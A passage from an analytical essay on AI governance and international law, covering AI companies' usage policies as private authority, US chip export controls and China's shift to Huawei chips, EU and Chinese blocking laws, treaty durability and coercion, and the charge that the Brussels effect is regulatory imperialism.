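| What follows from leaving or refusing? | Lost access, perhaps damages for a breach | No product | No answer | Penalties for the company |
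| Who can change the rule? | The company, within the contract | The company | The developer | The home state |
| Does it outlast the company's power? | Until the contract ends | Only formally | In copies already in use | Until the state repeals it |

No column contains a duty that one state owes another. If Uganda's government bought Claude and broke the usage policy, Anthropic could sue or end its access, but the United States would have no claim under a treaty.

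Model behaviour gives the oddest result on the last test because it can outlast the company that shaped it. A copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut it down. Its trained refusals would therefore remain even if Anthropic went bankrupt, though nobody would have a duty to keep using it.

### Is this private authority?

Political scientists have studied rule-making by companies for decades as "private authority". In *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter apply the term when an actor has the power to make decisions on an issue and others regard its use of that power as legitimate. Rodney Bruce Hall and Thomas Biersteker, in *The Emergence of Private Authority in Global Governance* (2002), likewise require some consent or recognition from the people governed. They distinguish market authority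 from the moral authority of campaign groups and the illicit authority of bodies such as mafias.

Anthropic's customers consent to its terms, but clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that they recognise its right to make rules. The excluded subsidiaries in Singapore did not consent. Hegseth flatly rejected Anthropic's right to make rules when he said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Much of Anthropic's power over these outsiders therefore does not count as authority under Cutler's definition.

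Anthropic has won more support from people its rules don't govern. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Many of these supporters may have been defending free speech or fair procedure rather than Anthropic's right to set limits on war.

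Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) applies less well to companies' own rules. It examines private bodies that write global standards, including ISO and IEC, and finds that countries have more influence there if their domestic standards systems can gather companies' views early and present them as a single position. This helps explain who shapes ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. But a company's usage policy has no committee, comment period or national delegation, so Kenya, which can send experts to ISO, has no equivalent way to shape Anthropic's policy.

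The missing seat is also a problem for companies' voluntary safety frameworks. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) calls such commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. He applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's test of whether people can effectively challenge decisions that affect them. Across six arrangements for governing AI, including court sentencing tools and the EU's AI Act, he found that legitimacy and the ability to challenge decisions were more consistently under strain than the ability to correct a system. Rost alone assigned the ratings, but it is hard to see how an applicant in Kampala could contest a change to Claude.

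### Influence or law?

On one view, private companies' rules are the purest form of influence-sustained dominance. Anthropic has no police or territory, and no foreign government has accepted its power to make rules. Outsiders comply because they would otherwise lose a product they want. Even the EU has to pass a law before companies adapt to it, whereas Anthropic can change its rules without a vote in any parliament, by publishing new terms online or training a new model.

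The opposing view is that companies' rules depend entirely on law. Courts enforce the contract, and property law protects the model from theft and lets its owner keep others out. The home state can override the company, as Washington did in June, so the company has only as much freedom as its government allows. Cutler's *Private Power and Global Authority* (2003) supports this view with the history of commercial law. She argues that treating merchants' rules as "private" hides how much they depend on states and how far they affect the public.

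The legal argument is correct about companies, but that does not make their rules a form of legally recognised dominance. A Kenyan court that enforced Anthropic's contract would be applying the same contract law it would apply for a baker with an unpaid bill, not recognising a special position for an American AI company. A treaty could strengthen a company's position. The unratified trade agreement between Malaysia and the United States, for example, would do so by limiting demands for source code. Malaysia would owe that duty to the United States, however, and Anthropic would only benefit from it.

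The claim about "purest form" is too strong for usage policies, since a customer who breaks one breaches a legal duty. The Nairobi company has no such duty when it follows EU rules in Uganda for convenience. The claim fits access bans and refusals much better, because they work without anyone owing a legal duty. Even there, some of the influence belongs to the United States, which can stop Anthropic from selling abroad or make it add safeguards. American courts limit that power, and Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from its own government. Kenya cannot rely on that power or on the courts' protection.

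### Rivals and open models

A company's rules have little force if customers can easily go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. An exclusion has more effect when rivals impose it too. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, but Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that their absence spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Those models now weaken the American companies' rules by giving excluded customers an alternative.

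Open-weight models weaken companies' rules further. A developer can attach a licence to a model it publishes, as Meta did when it excluded companies based in the EU from some versions of Llama, but it cannot see who runs the model or switch it off. Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use. These ratings assume that a cooperative company runs the model. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Controls on a cloud platform can still work after someone has trained away a model's own safeguards, but they apply only to people who use the platform.

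The Nairobi company could therefore avoid Anthropic's usage policy by downloading a Chinese model, if that model ranked applicants well enough. Recruitment software rarely needs the best model, so Anthropic has little power over it. Anthropic has more power over work such as finding unknown flaws in software, where few models could match Mythos when the company announced it in April 2026. Although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a month earlier, senior White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it.

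## Does a treaty make dominance more durable or more legitimate?

The United States controls foreign sales of AI chips, and the EU influences how some foreign companies build software, both without a treaty. Either could continue this way, so a treaty is worth negotiating only if it adds something. Other states may keep following an agreed rule after the power behind it declines, and they may follow it more willingly because they accepted it. Both benefits seem to depend on the treaty also restraining the stronger side, which dominant governments usually try to avoid.

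### Use, reshape, withdraw, replace

The legal scholar Nico Krisch begins with the benefits a dominant state gets from putting its preferences into shared rules. The state no longer has to bargain with every government over every case. Governments that had some say in a rule have more reason to follow it, so the rule is easier to enforce. The rule may also survive a later shift in power. Legitimacy strengthens these effects, because a government that thinks it ought to obey doesn't reconsider each time whether obeying serves its interests.

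In return, the dominant state loses some control. A treaty's rules normally apply to all its parties, so a state can't easily make law only for others. An institution also needs some independence to look like more than the dominant state's tool, and it may then decide against that state. Krisch concluded in 2005 that dominant states respond by using international law, reshaping it, withdrawing from it, or replacing it with their own domestic law, and the United States has done all four with AI.

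The United States tried to use its trade agreement with Malaysia to make following American export controls a treaty duty. Krisch expects dominant states to prefer such bilateral deals, because weaker states can combine against them in a larger negotiation. Between 1817 and 1822, for example, Britain failed at several conferences to win a general right to search ships for slaves. It then pursued the same right through separate treaties and had much more success.

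Pax Silica is an example of reshaping. The United States chose a declaration among selected partners instead of a treaty, and so gained their public support for its supply-chain policy without accepting any duty. Krisch notes that researchers have often found soft law as effective as binding law in getting states to comply, which makes it attractive to a government that wants to keep its freedom to act.

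The Council of Europe's AI convention is an example of withdrawal, since American negotiators helped to loosen the text but their government has not ratified it. Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026) argues that recent American policy goes further than Krisch's pattern, because sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) attack an institution the United States could simply have stayed out of. It also warns that rivals benefit. China and its partners now present themselves as defenders of international law, by which they mainly mean sovereignty and consent.

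For chips, the United States has mostly replaced international law with its own. Its November 2026 rule on data centres binds operators in Malaysia through American licensing, and American officials can rewrite it alone. The MATCH Act, now part of the annual defence bill, would extend this method to allied governments. Krisch described the same design in older American laws on drugs and human rights. Under those laws, Congress sets a standard for other countries, the president reports which have met it, and those that have not may face sanctions. Many Latin American governments changed their drug laws in response, and international organisations later adopted some of the American rules. Domestic law can therefore be a first step towards a treaty.

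Krisch's theory implies that a dominant power should want treaties most when it expects to decline, because they could preserve its preferences. He suggests that this partly explains why the United States built so many institutions after 1945. If American officials now expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up, they have a reason to seek treaties soon, while they can still offer chips in exchange. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Framework came closest to such an exchange. Krisch would probably say that the United States has not gone further because a treaty's constraints begin at once, while many of its benefits arrive years later, perhaps under another president.

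### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why a dominant state can often manage without treaties. Networks for payments, data and supplies tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, the Belgian company SWIFT, whose messages banks use to arrange payments, disconnected Iranian banks after the EU ordered it to and the United States threatened sanctions.

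The United States uses a chokepoint in the chip supply when it refuses an export licence. It also makes data centres report on their customers, so officials can see who is renting computing power. Neither measure requires the agreement of the country where the chips end up.

However, using a chokepoint gives others a reason to find a way around it, as Farrell and Newman recognised. China's market for AI chips is probably the best current test of how quickly they can. The available estimates of Nvidia's share of that market differ widely:

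| Estimate | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | Before the export controls | About 95% |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 2024 | 66% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 40% |
| Guancha, a Chinese news site | 2025 | 55% |
| IDC, a market research company | First half of 2026 | 34% |
| Bernstein's forecast | All of 2026 | 8% |

The most recent figures are IDC's, which The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives in most detail. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors in China from January to June 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and took 28 per cent of the market. These figures are hard to reconcile with Huang's statement in May that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. He may have meant official sales of new chips, while IDC did not specify which Nvidia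 products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 per cent of high-end sales in 2026, twice their share in 2025. That looks too high given the IDC figures, but every series shows Nvidia losing market share quickly.

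American controls only partly explain China's shift to domestic chips. Beijing had started steering buyers towards them by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that American law allows. China was subsidising its chip industry heavily in 2014, long before the first AI chip controls, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. The controls made it more urgent and gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

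The figures are also for chips rather than computing power, and China still can't make enough good chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors this year and was expected to fall short of demand. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. Memory is another weakness. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that in 2025 Bloomberg's analysts expected Huawei to keep relying on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory.

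China has therefore reduced its dependence on American chips much faster than its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. The objection to chokepoints applies to Nvidia's chips but, so far, mostly not to ASML's machines. A chokepoint might still give a government many years of influence, but the government can't count on keeping that influence, and each use of the chokepoint probably shortens it.

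### Laws against foreign laws

Governments can also forbid their companies to obey foreign rules, or threaten to retaliate. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bans European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions and lets them claim damages for losses those sanctions cause. It did not stop Total from leaving Iran in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice softened the ban in 2021, in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts. The court ruled that the bank could invoke the statute, but that judges must also consider how much the company stood to lose by keeping the contracts.

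The statute might work better for the ICC, which is in The Hague. The United States sanctioned the court as an institution on 9 October 2026. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* argues that firms supplying the court with food or electricity have much less to lose in America than a bank does. The Commission could add the sanctions to the statute without the member states or the European Parliament voting for it. But on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether it would, according to Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). The Commission has so far preferred diplomacy and a notice encouraging suppliers to keep supplying the court.

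The statute's list also omits American chip controls. Adding them would do little for ASML, which would still depend on the light sources it makes in San Diego and would have to break either European or American law.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument targets the foreign government instead. This 2023 regulation lets the EU respond with tariffs, limits on public contracts and other measures if a country uses or threatens trade restrictions to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The idea arose during the first Trump administration, but the immediate cause was China's retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 over its relations with Taiwan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies could arguably qualify as coercion too.

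The EU has never used its anti-coercion instrument. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs during a dispute over Greenland, and the European Parliament asked for the instrument to be used. The EU chose to negotiate, and Trump withdrew the threat. The instrument may have influenced his decision, but nobody outside the White House can know. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* attributes the lack of use to the procedure, because a qualified majority of governments must agree that coercion is happening before the EU can consider a response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) attributes it to a lack of political will.

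France and Germany want a faster trade instrument, under which the Commission could act unless a qualified majority of governments objected. The Commission plans to publish a proposal on 9 December, according to Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*. The main target is China, though it would also make EU threats against Washington more believable.

China has been quicker to use its own laws. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry ordered companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. Yilmaz (2026) reports in *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms* that this was the first order under blocking rules China adopted in 2021. The order gives Chinese parties a legal basis to sue companies, including foreign ones, for losses caused by those companies' compliance with the sanctions, according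 to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, replied that anyone who ignored the sanctions would face sanctions too (Global Times, *FM spokesperson responds to Rubio's threat to impose secondary sanctions*). The refiners' Chinese banks are the most exposed (Trivium China, 2026), since either government could penalize them. They can move payments into yuan, which American officials find harder to see. Companies can also apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause them exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that Beijing doubts its companies can always bear the consequences of defying Washington. The order has not deterred the United States from sanctioning other Chinese companies, including two in November over alleged dealings with Cuba.

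China has targeted EU law too. It issued two more regulations in April, and on 15 May its justice ministry used one of them for the first time, against an EU investigation into subsidies received by Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Beijing could in principle object in the same way to the AI Act's reach over companies abroad.

None of these laws has yet clearly freed a company from a foreign rule that it would lose too much by breaking. They can make obeying more expensive and may make a foreign government hesitate, but they don't replace the bank, machine or market a company would lose by disobeying. Companies caught between two such laws will probably follow whichever government can hurt them more.

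### Do treaties last longer?

Domestic rules can change quickly, as companies learned from the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework and from the EU's Digital Omnibus. A treaty would have made both changes harder.

But parties can leave a treaty, and the AI convention makes this easy. The Malaysian agreement collapsed before it entered into force. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A signature without ratification is weaker still. Social Europe counts 125 states that have ratified the ICC's founding treaty and 29 that signed but never ratified it, including Russia and the United States, whose signature did nothing to protect the court.

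Withdrawal is still less common than these examples suggest. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or fewer than one for every three treaties. This is decent evidence that treaties usually keep most of their members even when leaving is easy, but weaker evidence that they make states do things they dislike. Governments tend not to join treaties that would require those things, and many agreements require little.

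The best evidence that treaties make dominance more durable comes from those that gave a state a special position. Britain and France have kept their Security Council vetoes for about eighty years, despite losing their empires. Power based on a market or a supply chain has no such guarantee, and no AI treaty provides one.

Legal claims can also fail to preserve dominance. In the sixteenth century, Spain argued that a state could own land by discovering it and could also own parts of the sea. Both rules would have protected Spain's early lead. Krisch recounts that Britain, France and later the Netherlands insisted that a state had to occupy land effectively to own it. This rule suited powers that had started later, and it eventually prevailed. Spain could not secure its position in law because its rivals never accepted the discovery rule. The United States would face a similar difficulty if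 it tried to turn its claim over foreign-made chip machines into international law, with China objecting and the Netherlands unwilling.

A treaty therefore protects a dominant state mainly against its own decline, and only if enough other states still want to keep the treaty when that decline comes. Malaysia had little reason to keep its agreement, because the agreement did not guarantee the lower tariff. It might have kept to a treaty for much longer if the treaty had guaranteed the rate or a supply of chips.

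### Consent under pressure

A government that agrees to a treaty may have had little choice. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by force. During negotiations in 1968, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this was too vague and would make treaties insecure. The conference compromised on a separate declaration that condemns military, political and economic coercion but does not void treaties.

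Even a state that says it accepted a treaty under military threat has to prove it. In 1961 Iceland and Britain agreed that either could take disputes over wider fishing limits to the International Court of Justice. When Britain did so in 1972, Iceland replied that it had made the agreement while the Royal Navy was protecting British trawlers off its coast. The court accepted that a threat of force would make an agreement void, but held that a vague accusation was not enough. Cuba would have had a stronger case if this rule had existed in 1903, because it had to accept an American right of intervention before the United States would end its military occupation.

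Article 52 would not have helped Malaysia, which faced tariffs rather than military force. There is a decent argument for excluding economic pressure from the article. Most treaties involve hard bargaining, and it is difficult to say where that becomes coercion. If economic pressure made treaties void, a poor country might also struggle to find partners, who would fear that it could later cite its poverty to get out of the treaty.

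But the rule determines only whether a treaty is valid, and a valid treaty can still be unfair. Malaysia made its promises to reduce a tariff that the United States had just announced. Making concessions to remove a threat that the other side has just created is weak evidence of willing consent, even if the agreement is legally valid. Critics in Malaysia had good reason to object to the terms without claiming the agreement was void.

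### Voice, inequality and the freedom to differ

The case for treaties is strongest when many states negotiate together. Weaker states can then form coalitions, trade votes, reject a bad text and gain rights that stronger states must respect. Peru's win against the EU in their sardine dispute depended on a trade agreement that bound them both. Kenya can complain to Brussels about a rule in the AI Act, but the Act gives it no right to an answer.

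Kenya would have gained little from the AI convention's negotiations because it did not take part in them. Malaysia did negotiate with the United States, but it did so alone. The benefit of taking part therefore depends on which countries are negotiating and what they can refuse. Neither example shows a dominant power giving poorer countries much influence over AI rules.

Some critics go further and argue that treaties make inequality permanent. Koskenniemi (2025), in *The Laws That Rule Us*, largely agrees with the historian Perry Anderson that the UN Charter's "sovereign equality" hides a hierarchy. Krisch adds that even identical duties can favour the stronger economy. The nineteenth-century treaties that opened Chinese ports to Western trade, for instance, dealt formally with trade and foreigners' rights in certain ports, but they helped much richer countries extend their power into China.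 A ban on demands for source code works similarly today, because it would matter far more to American software companies in Malaysia than to Malaysian ones in America.

Koskenniemi thinks, however, that critics spend too much effort on treaties and diplomacy, which he considers the weak part of the law. Property, contract and other largely domestic law do more to distribute power, and people rarely question them. In AI, for example, Anthropic's ownership of its models and the terms it offers customers affect a company in Nairobi every day, even though there is no treaty that Kenya could have refused to sign. Avoiding unequal treaties would leave that inequality in place.

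One defence of market adoption is that it leaves governments free to make their own rules. If the Nairobi company sells its European version in Kampala, Uganda can still pass a different law, and Ugandan developers who never export can ignore the AI Act. Uganda would give up some of that freedom by ratifying a treaty with the same rules. The defence is sound for legal freedom, but it is weaker for a country that imports all its software, because no supplier may bother to make what its parliament requires.

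### The charge of regulatory imperialism

In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) rejects the idea that countries follow EU rules freely and calls the spread of these rules "regulatory imperialism". The paper's publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a Washington think tank that favours light regulation and has received funding from large American technology companies. Its position and funding are reasons to check the paper's evidence but not to dismiss it.

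Bhatti argues that the EU writes rules for a rich economy and poorer countries copy them to keep access to its market, but their companies and regulators then can't afford the cost. The best example is Kenya, whose data-protection law the EU supported and later held up as a model. Kenya still has no adequacy decision, so European companies can't send personal data there as freely as they can to Argentina. Kenya's regulator also reported a 76 per cent shortfall in the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Bhatti cites Cape Verde as further evidence that such laws can produce paperwork without much protection. The authority there approved more than 1,300 data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody.

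Some of the economic evidence is much weaker. Bhatti cites a study that linked restrictions on data to a 9.1 per cent fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so it can't explain the fall over most of that period. Other figures concern the costs to European companies, and the report contains much less about what people gain from data protection. The GDPR also doesn't generally require companies to store data inside a country, though its limits on transfers can encourage them to.

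Most of this is also about data protection, and copying those rules at least offered the hope of a reward, which copying the AI Act does not. By Bhatti's own account, India and South Africa have chosen not to follow the Act and rely instead on existing laws and sector-specific rules. If large developing countries can refuse, "coercion" is too strong a word for the Act's influence on legislation. The word better describes the position of exporters, especially small ones, because compliance costs take a larger share of the Nairobi company's revenue than of Microsoft's.

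Bhatti recommends that poorer countries write flexible rules of their own and cooperate regionally. That could give them more bargaining power, but it would not help Kenya get an adequacy decision, which only the Commission can grant. A treaty might help if it set out the conditions Kenya had to meet, obliged the EU to open data flows once Kenya met them, and gave Kenya a right to complain if the EU refused. The EU has little reason to offer such a treaty, since Kenya has already copied the law without one.
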